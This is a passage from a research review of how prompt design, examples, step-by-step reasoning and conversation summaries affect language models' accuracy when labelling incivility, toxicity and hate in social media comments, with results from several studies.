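A definition can also worsen results if it replaces a familiar name. Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, tested four prompts on 560 YouTube and X comments from 2021 in which people objected to what someone else had written. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier) had to identify which of seven tactics each objection used. The tactics include ad hominem attacks, which insult the other person, and "content threats", which, despite the name, insult what the person wrote. These labels overlap with incivility but don't measure it.

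One prompt gave the names of the tactics, another gave their definitions instead, and both included an example of each. Replacing the names with definitions raised GPT-4's F1 for four tactics and lowered it for three. For ad hominem attacks, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.55 because recall dropped from 62% to 41%. "Ad hominem" is an old and common term, so GPT-4 had presumably learned its meaning, and removing the name took away useful information.

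GPT-4 still confused insults to a person with insults to a comment when given the definitions. Its F1 on content threats fell from 0.41 to 0.14. When asked about one tactic at a time, it classified "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" as an attack on the comment's content. Definitions of toxicity and incivility often depend on this distinction between attacking people and attacking their arguments.

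### Restricting the answer

In Li and colleagues' study, the answer format had the strongest effect. One prompt repeated the question the raters had answered, with the options "Yes" and "No". GPT-3.5 often gave a hedged answer or a lecture instead of choosing one, and for "offensive" the team set aside 850 unclear replies. Another prompt used the same definitions but told the model to "only respond with yes or no". The flag rates below follow from the published precision and recall, and the middle column leaves out the unclear replies.

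| Concept | Raters | GPT-3.5, raters' question | GPT-3.5, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 12% | 30% | 9% |
| Offensive | 25% | 43% | 20% |
| Toxic | 23% | 59% | 42% |

With the stricter format, accuracy rose for all three concepts, for example from 63% to 75% for "toxic". But F1 for the flagged class improved only for "toxic", from 0.55 to 0.61. For "hateful" it fell from 0.43 to 0.39, because recall dropped from 74% to 34%. The format worked much like a higher threshold. It helped where the model had been flagging far too many comments, but elsewhere it made the model miss comments that the raters had flagged.

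A third version asked for yes or no on the first line and an explanation on the second. GPT-3.5 then labeled 19% of comments hateful, about twice as many as when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. The request itself must have caused the increase, since the model wrote the explanation after the label. This differs from asking a model to reason step by step before it answers.

The choice of allowed answers also affects accuracy. When Green and colleagues added a "No Match" option to the prompt that listed the tactics' names, GPT-4's recall on "self control", one of the rarer tactics, fell from 59% to 33%. Every comment in their data was an objection of some kind, so "No Match" was always a wrong answer. In an ordinary forum, where most comments are harmless, the prompt would need such an option.

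Green and colleagues' fourth prompt asked about one tactic at a time, giving its name and definition but no example. The model had to answer yes or no and then give its reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4 had its best result on ad hominem attacks, an F1 of 0.74, and its worst on "logical disqualification", 0.45. GPT-4o identified no physical threats, though it had reached an F1 of 0.91 on them when choosing from a list of names. Green and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the newer model too specialised. A fault in the format of its replies, or in how the software read them, seems at least as likely, because the model could recognise threats under the other prompts. Reading a few dozen raw replies would usually show which explanation is right.

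### Rules and exceptions

Majumdar and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on detailed instructions, since they used 2026 models and included rudeness among their labels. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, similar posts that it had not moderated, and posts by established organisations. Two members of the team labelled every post (kappa = 0.81), and a third settled disagreements. The nine harm labels also cover nudity, gore and self-harm, and many posts contain images, so the overall scores do not show how well the models detect rudeness specifically.

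Every prompt contained short descriptions of the labels, totaling 242 words. Some prompts added Bluesky's 1,574-word community guidelines, which give the reasons for its policy. Others added 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions, and the longest prompts included all three.

On random posts, the detailed rules lowered the flag rate and raised F1 for all twelve models. Richer instructions roughly halved flag rates and improved F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines were longer but helped less, and they didn't reduce flagging in every model. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached 0.52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it missed most of the posts the team considered harmful.

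These gains came from a small number of posts. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, about 95% of the decisions on random posts were the same under all four prompts. But the team had judged only 2.7% of those posts harmful, so correcting a few labels can raise F1 substantially. If a model catches 18 of the 27 harmful posts in a sample of 1,000 and also flags 40 harmless ones, its precision is 31% and its F1 is 0.42. If a list of exceptions then removes 20 of the wrong flags, precision rises to 47% and F1 to 0.55, although only 2% of the labels have changed. On the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which were harmful, extra detail in the prompt made hardly any difference, and the four leading models all scored 0.92 with the full policy.

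There are so few harmful posts that catching one more raises a model's recall by almost four points. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Detailed rules helped all twelve models, which is more convincing than any single score.

The team's labelling guidelines treated strong language without a target as safe, and the exceptions in the prompt did much the same. The rules therefore helped at least partly by giving the models the standard the team would use to score them, as a definition should. Exceptions copied from another platform's policy might well lower the score.

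Detailed rules don't settle every case. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 often chose "rude" where Qwen3.5 chose "safe". When the team asked the models to justify these decisions, Gemma 4 more often cited the description of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Justifications given afterwards may not reveal what determined the label, but the pattern is plausible because a policy with both a rule and an exception can support either answer. Two team members reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases, so the policy's wording was probably not the only problem.

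Some models also use a policy poorly. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a small model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of random posts, while the general-purpose Mistral model it builds on flagged 10%. Part of that gap may arise because Shieldstral answered ten separate questions about each post, and one score above 0.5 was enough to flag it.

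Specialised communities need their own exceptions. *Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) reviews research on toxicity among software developers, for example in their comments on each other's code. For software engineering, it adopts a definition of toxicity that lists name-calling, insults, threats, personal attacks, flirtation, references to sexual activities, and swearing. Read literally, this definition makes a comment toxic for calling a feature "a pain in the ass", which Jigsaw's definition probably would not. The labelling rules behind the definition also make an exception for developers who call themselves or their own work stupid, but a model given only the list is not told about it.

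### Length and style

If detailed rules help, the reason could be the information in them or simply their length. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) provides evidence on both. Its data are 2,115 requests that users typed to generate playlists, which moderators labelled for categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The results show how a model responds to the text of a policy, but they may not carry over exactly to judging rudeness.

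The team rewrote the same policy with bullet points, concisely, verbosely, in plain language for human annotators, and with altered punctuation. The version with bullet points had the highest average accuracy and the verbose one the lowest. The file format (plain text, XML, YAML or JSON) also made some difference. But average accuracy rose when the team lengthened the policy by adding facts and examples, in five steps from a single line to full guidelines. The two results are consistent if length helps only when it adds information, since the verbose version said the same thing in more words.

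Average accuracy can hide differences between styles. The concise policy and the one with altered punctuation had nearly the same average accuracy (78.97% and 78.90%), but their accuracy on individual categories differed, so they made mistakes on different requests. Larger models were less sensitive to style, but even among the most capable ones the team tested, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotators' version than with bullet points, while the overall averages were almost the same. A researcher interested only in incivility should therefore compare prompts by their accuracy on incivility rather than by a benchmark's overall score.

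The effect of extra detail also varied by category, perhaps partly because the added details were of different kinds. The longer version of Spotify's hate policy mainly added violations, such as dehumanising statements, slurs and praise for hate groups, while the longer version of Bluesky's description of rudeness added exceptions. Listing more violations should make a model flag more comments, and listing exceptions should make it flag fewer, so which kind of detail helps depends on which error the model is making. A longer list of insults is unlikely to help a model that already flags twice as many comments as the human raters did.

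### Adding examples

Adding labelled examples didn't work well in the early tests. When Mu and colleagues added one example per label, GPT-3.5's macro-F1 fell on four of the six tasks. It rose on sarcasm and on hate speech, where it went from 69.1 to 71.8, about the same gain as with a written description. They suspect that the longer prompts interfered with the instructions. One example per label also gives the model very little information, particularly if the example is unusual.

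Majumdar and colleagues' prompts included ten examples per label, taken from Bluesky's moderation decisions, plus ten safe posts. The prompts kept the short label descriptions but left out the guidelines and detailed rules, so the experiment compares examples against instructions and doesn't test the two together. The team tried selecting examples at random, selecting the most typical posts for each label, and selecting the posts most similar to the one under review.

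Typical examples worked best. On random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.59 with these examples and 0.60 with the full written policy, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.42 and 0.41. With only about 27 harmful posts, both differences are too small to matter. Gemma 4's score fell from 0.52 with the policy to 0.47 with the examples. It caught 92% of the harmful posts instead of 67%, but its precision dropped from 42% to 31%.

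Choosing the examples most similar to the post being classified worked worst, even though a human moderator would also look for a close precedent. Averaged over ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar examples. Much of the increase came from posts wrongly labeled "rude", which rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Llama 4 Scout alone wrongly labeled 291 safe posts as rude.

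Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial features, such as particular words, instead of judging the content. The choice of examples probably encouraged this. The prompt for a harmless post containing a swear word would include the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", most of which presumably contained swear words. The safe examples all came from organisations such as news media, universities and government bodies, which rarely swear, so a casual post would often resemble the rude examples more than the safe ones. Adding safe examples from ordinary users, including some who swear harmlessly, might have reduced the problem, but the team did not test this.

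For the open models, the examples would not all fit into one prompt, so the team asked about sexual, graphic and hostile content separately and flagged a post if any of the three answers was "unsafe". This put the open models at a further disadvantage, because each harmless post had three chances of being falsely flagged.

Examples also make labelling slower and more expensive, especially when they contain images. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full written policy and about 10 with typical examples. For the two commercial models, examples cost roughly three times as much as instructions. More detailed instructions can also raise the cost. Labelling all 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 Terra cost $17 with the short descriptions and $63 with the full policy, partly because the model reasoned for longer. But with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the full policy cost $41, less than the $48 for descriptions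 and detailed rules without the guidelines, because the model needed less reasoning.

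## Do intermediate reasoning steps make the labels better?

Intermediate reasoning steps sometimes improve the labels, but less reliably than their success in mathematics would suggest. They seem to help most when an insult is implied. They can also lead a model to label a harmless comment as offensive, or to settle on one interpretation of a comment that different people interpret differently.

Researchers can add reasoning in three ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, they include a line such as "Let's think step by step", and the model reasons freely before it gives a label. They can instead list questions for the model to answer in order, such as whether the comment quotes somebody else. The third way is to use a reasoning model, which needs no such instruction because its developer has trained it, largely on problems with checkable answers, to reason at length before replying.

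A model predicts each token from the text before it, so written reasoning affects the label only if it comes first. If x is the comment and r is a chain of reasoning the model might write, then

P(toxic | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(toxic | x, r)

where the sum covers all possible chains. Suppose someone in the cycle lane thread politely suggests closing a junction to cars, and another user replies, "Brilliant. Another traffic genius who never leaves his sofa." If 60% of the possible chains treat this as mockery and end in "Yes", and 40% treat it as a friendly joke and end in "No", the overall probability of "Yes" is 0.6. But a single run contains only one chain, and after it the probability of "Yes" is close to 1 or 0. That makes it a poor score for setting a threshold. To recover the 0.6, a researcher would have to run the prompt many times and count the answers.

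### Why reasoning might help or hurt

The sofa comment contains no rude word. To see the insult, a reader has to assume that someone who never goes out knows nothing about traffic, and conclude that "genius" can't be sincere. If the model writes these steps down, they become part of the text from which it predicts the label. *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem* (2022) provides chains of such steps from a remark to its offensive interpretation. Its experiments with the models of the time were a proof of concept that following these chains could work better than classifying the remark directly.

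Intermediate reasoning can also lead a model to a bad conclusion. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 models questions that the text didn't answer. One question mentioned a Mormon man and a Hindu man and asked which had more than one wife. The model correctly chose "Not enough info" when asked directly, but when asked to think step by step, it reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. Across the tests, chain-of-thought increased stereotyped answers by 8.8 points on average. These are old models and the task was not labelling comments, but a labeller could make the same kind of mistake, because almost any criticism can be read as an insult if the model assumes something the comment doesn't say.

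People may also judge tone all at once, which *SarcasmBench* (2024) gives as the reason chain-of-thought helped less with sarcasm than it does with mathematics. In *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) found that chain-of-thought made very little difference to judging sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that it consistently lowered GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's agreement with human labels of financial texts, though it may have helped with the more ambiguous ones. For emotion and morality, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, argue that the reasoning mostly repeats what the model already assumed, whatever the examples in the prompt show. None of these studies measured incivility, but sentiment and sarcasm are closer to it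 than arithmetic is.

### Implied incivility

The most direct test on incivility used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Collaborative Human-AI Risk Annotation*, Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2024) built an annotation tool called CHAIRA on this model and tried four prompts. They defined incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone towards a forum, its participants or its topic. Their six categories included name-calling, vulgarity and "aspersion" (disparaging an idea, plan or behaviour). The data were 457 comments from an online experiment, 45% of which human coders had labelled uncivil. The agreement figures for the prompts come from 50 of these comments.

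| Prompt | Contents | Agreement with human coder | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Instruction to label the text and explain why | 66% | 0.26 |
| Definition | Adds the definition and six categories | 72% | 0.48 |
| Few-shot | Adds an example of each category | 78% | 0.54 |
| Two-stage chain-of-thought | Adds a step-by-step instruction and a corrective conversation | 86% | 0.71 |
| Two human coders, on 45 comments | | 88% | 0.76 |

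The last prompt came close to human agreement, but it beat the few-shot prompt by four comments out of 50. The reasoning may not have produced this gain, because the prompt also kept the examples, added a conversation in which a coder had corrected the model, and ended with a reminder to keep implicit incivility in mind.

The conversation concerned a comment that accused a politician of "puffing and boasting" before an election. GPT-3.5 first called it civil, a legitimate critique. The coder replied that aspersion can be implicit and nuanced, and asked what the model thought. The model then found implicit aspersions and changed its label. The coder's reply gave away the expected answer, so the reversal is weak evidence that the model can find implied insults by reasoning. The conversation did give a clear example of how little it took for the coders to consider a comment uncivil.

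That was probably the information the model lacked. If all its replies contained a usable label, the zero-shot agreement and kappa imply that it flagged only seven to nine of the 50 comments, while the coder had marked about 22 as uncivil. A prompt that makes the model flag insinuation more readily will raise agreement on such a sample. On a forum where 8% of comments are uncivil, the same prompt could wrongly flag many civil comments.

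Park and colleagues also report that the model's explanations changed the human coder's mind several times. The coder had labelled this comment civil: "And around Nancy's wall on Capitol Hill. Make that wall to keep them in". The model explained that it mocked Nancy Pelosi and implied hostility toward immigrants, and the team accepted that the coder had missed this. The model reasonably identified the reference to Pelosi, but "them" could just as well mean the politicians on Capitol Hill. If so, the model's explanation added the hostility toward immigrants, an example of how a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer of a reading that the text barely supports.

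### A sarcastic comment, step by step

Prescribed steps give the model less room to wander. Zhang and Bertaglia (2026), in *LinGO*, wrote five for political posts, mainly to separate people who are uncivil from people who quote or condemn somebody else's incivility. Applied to the sofa comment, they work like this:

| Step | Question | Answer | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text refer to another person's statement or behaviour? | Yes, to the suggestion about the junction | Step 2 |
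| 2 | Is that statement or behaviour uncivil? | No, the suggestion was polite | Step 4 |
| 3 | Does the author report the incivility, endorse it, criticise it or reply in kind? | Skipped | |
| 4 | Is the author's own text uncivil, openly or implicitly? | Yes, the praise is insincere and belittles the other user | Step 5 |
| 5 | Is it explicit or implicit? | Implicit, because "brilliant" and "genius" are compliments | Label: implicit |

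Step 2 requires the earlier post, so a model that is given only the reply has to guess. If the earlier post had been an insult, the path would have gone through step 3 and the label would have been "escalate".

Step 4 is still the original question. The sequence identifies who said what but includes no instructions for recognising irony, so a model that takes "brilliant" literally will answer "no" and label the comment harmless. A further step could ask whether the praise fits the rest of the sentence. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts based on contradictions and cues, and reports a 3.5% improvement with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

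The researcher must also decide whether "implicit" counts as uncivil. Zhang and Bertaglia's example is "Brilliant leadership, if the goal was to embarrass the nation", which they read as criticism without really harmful intent. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used a GPT-4.1 prompt that counts sarcastic and mocking language as the mildest grade of incivility. Under the tone-based definition, the sofa comment is uncivil because it dismisses a person. The GPT-4.1 prompt also has a single rule for quotation, which tells the model to judge the author's posture when a tweet quotes incivility to condemn it. For a simple yes-or-no label, such a rule may achieve most of what steps 1 to 3 do.

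Mistakes can accumulate across steps. The sofa comment passes through four steps, and if the model had an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get all four right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. But some mistakes don't change the final label. For example, a wrong "no" at step 1 leads straight to step 4 and the same label.

Zhang and Bertaglia tested reasoning steps on Portuguese posts by political influencers during Brazil's 2022 election. An earlier classifier had flagged each post for one of four forms of incivility: impoliteness, hate speech, violent rhetoric or threats to democratic institutions. The task was to say how each post related to the form it was flagged for. The scores below are weighted F1 on 400 test posts. "Retrieved examples" means that software added labelled posts similar to the one under review.

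| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.130 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.578 | 0.413 | 0.283 |
| Retrieved examples, no steps | 0.640 | 0.664 | 0.551 |
| Retrieved examples and steps | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.489 |

Chain-of-thought helped all three models, which is the best evidence in its favour on incivility. Accuracy was still low, at best 52% with zero-shot prompts and 58% with chain-of-thought. Always answering "none of these" would have been 57% accurate, because in 57% of the test posts the coders had not found the form of incivility that the classifier had flagged.

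The difference between the last two rows is the fairest measure of the steps' effect, because both methods used labelled examples. The steps raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini by about 3.5 points and lowered the score of Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest of the three, by 6. Zhang and Bertaglia suspect that Haiku made more errors early in the sequence. The best result, 0.699, relied on labelled examples, so it isn't zero-shot. In another version, software used the labelled posts only to reword the prompt. The steps then scored 0.614, 0.550 and 0.348, above chain-of-thought for all three models, but the rewording still depended on human labels. The study has no result for the steps as first written, so it can't show whether the steps alone beat free reasoning. It also provides little evidence about sarcasm, because only ten of the 400 test posts were implicitly uncivil. The human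 labels were uncertain too, with the two coders agreeing on 67% of posts.

The paper describes an output format in which the model answers the steps before giving the label, but the full prompt it prints puts the label first. This matters to anyone who copies the prompt, because answers written after the label can't affect it. Any benefit from the steps must then come from the instructions themselves or from reasoning the model does before its visible reply.

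### Giving the model the missing premise

If models miss implied hostility because they fail to draw the inference, supplying it should fix the problem. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested this in *SoftHateBench* on veiled hostility towards groups, which this report classes as intolerance, not rudeness. They had a language model rewrite 4,745 hateful posts as reasonable-sounding arguments. A typical argument states a shared value ("Groups that increase crime harm the community") and a claim about a group ("They increase crime in our town"), and leaves the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled.

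The less visible the hostility was, the less often the systems detected it. Averaged over all the systems tested, the share of posts flagged as hateful fell from 77% for the original posts to 44% for the basic rewrites and 21% for the most veiled version. Three small models then received the unstated premise, that the group harms the community, and later also the general rule linking it to the conclusion, that whatever causes harm should be controlled. On the most veiled posts, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise alone and to 94.2% with both.

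Su and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise hate but had not reconstructed the argument. The result fits that explanation, but the added premise is itself openly hostile to a group, so it makes a veiled post fairly plain. The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A model given a hostile premise alongside an innocent post about crime might well flag that post too.

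Three annotators checked 500 posts from the most veiled tier, and a majority judged that a reader could infer a hostile position from only 64% of them. Qwen3-4B flagged 94% of that tier when given the premise, so it probably flagged many posts in which readers without the premise would have seen no hostility.

General training in reasoning did not close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, flagged 10.7% of the most veiled posts, compared with 42.0% for Gemma3-4B, a smaller ordinary model. But GPT-OSS-20B also flagged fewer of the original hateful posts (79% against 97%), so it may have applied a stricter standard for calling any post hateful. Without false positive rates, the study's results don't show whether the difference came from a stricter standard or worse understanding.

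### Comments that divide people

Reasoning models are rewarded in training for reaching the one correct answer, which questions about rudeness often lack. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps models predict how annotators will disagree. Models estimated the share of annotators who would give a text a particular label, such as hate speech. If two of five annotators called a post hateful and the model estimated 10%, its error was 0.30. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models of five sizes with ordinary models built on the same base, which were run with and without chain-of-thought. The five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot replies.

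On texts where at least a third of annotators had dissented from the majority, the reasoning models had the smaller error in only 18% of comparisons with ordinary models. Chain-of-thought, by contrast, improved the ordinary models' estimates on these texts in 70% of comparisons. So writing out some reasoning was not the problem in itself. The figures for hate speech alone, averaged over model sizes and without examples in the prompt, are more mixed:

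| Hate speech posts | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, chain-of-thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, random posts | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| Error, posts that divided annotators | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| F1 for the majority label, random posts | 0.294 | 0.373 | 0.394 |

Here the reasoning models did best on a random selection of posts and did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought only on divisive posts. When Ni and colleagues instead asked for the most likely human label and sampled ten answers, reasoning models also predicted the majority label better in 62.5% of comparisons across all datasets. Reasoning models are therefore less risky for a researcher who only wants to reproduce majority votes than for one who wants to know which comments people would disagree about.

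To find out why the models differed, the team read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart had disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model relied mainly on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Both had received the same prompt, which explicitly told them to consider disagreement. For the sofa comment, the reasoning model might classify the mockery as a rule violation and predict that nearly all raters would flag it, even though many would have found it funny.

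Reasoning can also fail to improve labels when a task has detailed guidelines and an agreed answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, all labelled by specialists. Chain-of-thought lowered the average accuracy of all four non-reasoning models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Of the two reasoning models, o3-mini never significantly beat the best non-reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on two of the five datasets, but only when the non-reasoning model used chain-of-thought. When three models discussed their labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one. These domains are far from incivility and the models are old, so the results may not hold for newer models labelling incivility.

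### Longer reasoning and harder cases

A reasoning model's output also shows how much it reasoned about each comment. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared this with the time people took to make the same decisions. He showed 1,854 Americans pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same 27,810 pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning.

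Depending on the model, models chose the same post as the human participant in 51–63% of the pairs they reasoned about most (the top fifth) and 75–95% of the pairs they reasoned about least (the bottom fifth). Guessing would give 50%, so some models did little better than chance on the pairs they reasoned about most.

Closely matched posts make a model reason longer and also make people disagree with one another, so long reasoning can accompany disagreement between the model and the human judges without causing it. Suppose 95% of people would choose the same post in an easy pair, but only 55% in a hard one. A model that always picks the more popular post will agree with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time on the easy pair and 55% on the hard one, however long it reasons. Each pair in the experiment had only one human judge, so Davidson could not measure how often people agreed with one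 another. He also points out that the pairs had no correct answer.

To test the effect of reasoning length, Ni and colleagues made reasoning models continue whenever they were about to stop, keeping the model and texts the same in each comparison. The extra reasoning rarely improved the models' estimates significantly. *SafePyramid* (2026) compared how well GPT-5.5 applied written policies at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort helped when rules depended on one another or the policy set out an unfamiliar framework, but changed little when each rule stood alone. Extra reasoning might therefore help more with a long policy with exceptions, like Bluesky's, than with a standalone rule such as "Flag dismissive remarks about people."

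The effect of reasoning is hard to compare across models from different companies. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic lets users cap the number of reasoning tokens, while OpenAI and Google offer levels of effort that don't correspond to each other. The lowest setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash still includes a little reasoning. If a study reports only "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" for models from different companies, its results therefore partly reflect how much each model reasoned.

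Reasoning length may be more useful as a warning than as a way to improve labels. For single decisions, it correlated only weakly with people's response times (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. A platform could use length to find the kinds of comment that need human review, but it would be a poor guide to any one comment. The reasoning may also show what information the model used, though a stated reason may not be the real basis for a label. In one summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a post's 26 likes as a sign of greater potential harm, but the number of likes would be irrelevant to a study of tone.

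Reasoning about every comment is also often too slow and costly for large platforms, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. These platforms typically reserve language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and leave the rest to smaller, faster models. *AdaGuard* (2026) instead uses a single model that predicts whether a policy will be hard to apply to a text and writes out its reasoning only if so, aiming to match the accuracy of full reasoning with far fewer tokens. For incivility, accuracy depends heavily on that prediction, because a model that misses the insult in a comment like the one about the sofa may judge the comment easy and skip the reasoning.

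## Does summarising the discussion first help?

A summary can help a model predict whether a discussion will turn toxic, if the prompt specifies in detail what the summary should keep. The best evidence comes from an old model tested on 100 discussions. Later studies report much higher scores, but they compare one kind of summary with another, never with the full discussion.

All of this research is about forecasting rather than detection. A detection model has to recognise a toxic comment that already exists, while a forecasting model sees only the earlier comments and has to predict whether a toxic one will follow. If someone in the cycle lane thread writes, "You keep saying that, but you still haven't answered my question," a detector should not flag it, but a forecaster has to estimate whether it is the start of a derailment, the point at which a civil discussion turns towards personal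 attack or toxicity.

Summaries might help detection too, for example by showing that two users have been mocking each other for the last ten comments. They might also cause false positives, because a model given the summary "the tone has become hostile" may flag the next comment even if it is polite. None of the studies below tested either possibility, so they are only indirect evidence for a researcher who wants to label existing comments.

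Most forecasting studies use two collections known as Conversations Gone Awry. One contains discussions between Wikipedia editors, some of which end in a personal attack. The other comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A discussion there counts as derailed if moderators removed a comment for being "rude or hostile to other users", a criterion that covers incivility as well as toxicity. Half the discussions in each collection derail, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

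The usual baseline is CRAFT, a neural network that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) introduced in *Trouble on the Horizon*. CRAFT first learns from unlabelled discussions how conversations tend to develop. It then re-estimates the risk of derailment after every new comment.

### Summaries of conversation dynamics

An ordinary summary of the cycle lane thread might read, "Residents discuss closing a junction to cars. Some think it would make cycling safer, while others expect more traffic on side streets." This doesn't help predict an insult. A summary of conversation dynamics leaves out most of the topic and describes how people treat one another: "Speaker 1 politely makes a proposal. Speaker 2 replies with sarcastic praise. Speaker 1 becomes defensive, and the exchange grows more personal."

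Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024) introduced such summaries in *How did we get here?* and first had people write them. Annotators working alone kept leaving out things they took for granted, such as whether a remark was rude or merely blunt. The team therefore paired each annotator with a second person who had not seen the discussion and could ask about its tone. Writing fifty summaries took about 140 hours. The summaries averaged 71 words and the discussions 940.

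The team then had GPT-3.5 write summaries with three different prompts. The first asked for an ordinary summary in 80 words. The second asked for the discussion's trajectory and briefly told the model to include tone and tactics and leave out specific arguments. The third, the "procedural" prompt, gave detailed instructions adapted from those for the annotators, with fragments of example summaries. After seeing a few labelled examples, GPT-3.5 then forecast from the summary alone whether the discussion would derail. The test set had 100 discussions from Change My View, each without its last three comments and the toxic comment, if there was one.

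| What the forecaster read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript (CRAFT) | 56.0% |
| Transcript (GPT-3.5) | 60.0% |
| Ordinary summary | 58.3% |
| Summary from the short dynamics prompt | 58.8% |
| Summary from the procedural prompt | 67.3% |

Ordinary summaries did slightly worse than transcripts. Summaries helped when the procedural prompt told the model in detail what to keep, but not when the instruction was brief. The example fragments may also have contributed, because only the procedural prompt contained them. The gain over transcripts was small, at about seven discussions in 100, although Hua and colleagues averaged the result over four sets of summaries.

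A summary contains no information about the discussion that isn't already in the transcript, so it can help only by making the useful parts easier for the forecaster to find. That probably helped GPT-3.5, which handled long texts poorly. Two smaller models trained on 234 discussions, BART and Longformer, were no better than chance on transcripts (50% and 51%) but reached 63.0% and 61.5% on procedural summaries. Current models read long texts far better, so summaries may help them less.

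People did not forecast more accurately from summaries either. Twenty students were right 60% of the time with transcripts, 59% with GPT-3.5's procedural summaries and 62% with human-written ones. But they took 45 seconds with a GPT-3.5 summary and 31 with a human-written one, compared with 132 with a transcript. For a moderator with hundreds of discussions to watch, the time saved could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

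GPT-3.5 did not fully follow its instructions. Hua and colleagues read 20 human-written summaries and 20 by GPT-3.5, and found that all the human-written ones mentioned tone, compared with 75% of the machine ones. Changes in tone appeared in 75% of the human-written summaries and 50% of the machine ones. GPT-3.5 also used more words on the topic than the human writers did, despite instructions not to.

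### The two-step method on GitHub

In *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (March 2025), Imran, Zita and colleagues adapted summaries of conversation dynamics to discussions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report bugs and discuss changes. They revised the method in *Toxicity Ahead* (December 2025). Both papers use Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

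One prompt produces the summary and another turns it into a forecast. The summary prompt uses least-to-most prompting, which splits a task into ordered smaller steps, each building on the last. In the December version, the model must:

1. identify the main elements of the discussion;
2. leave out technical claims, code names and quotations;
3. infer what each participant wants;
4. identify rhetorical tactics;
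5. track how the tone changes;
6. find what triggers tension;
7. combine all this into a short summary.

The forecasting prompt gives the model only the summary and the definition of toxicity. The model returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the discussion will become toxic. The researcher then applies a threshold to this probability.

The summary prompt tells the model to write only the final summary, so the model can't build on written answers to the earlier steps. The numbered steps therefore work mainly as a detailed list of what to look for, much like Hua and colleagues' procedural prompt. Both GitHub versions include example phrases and part or all of an example summary, so they aren't strictly zero-shot, although they contain no labelled discussions.

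The best results were these, with the counts of errors from each paper's error analysis:

| | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Derailed threads | 127 | 159 |
| Other threads | 696 | 207 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.3 |
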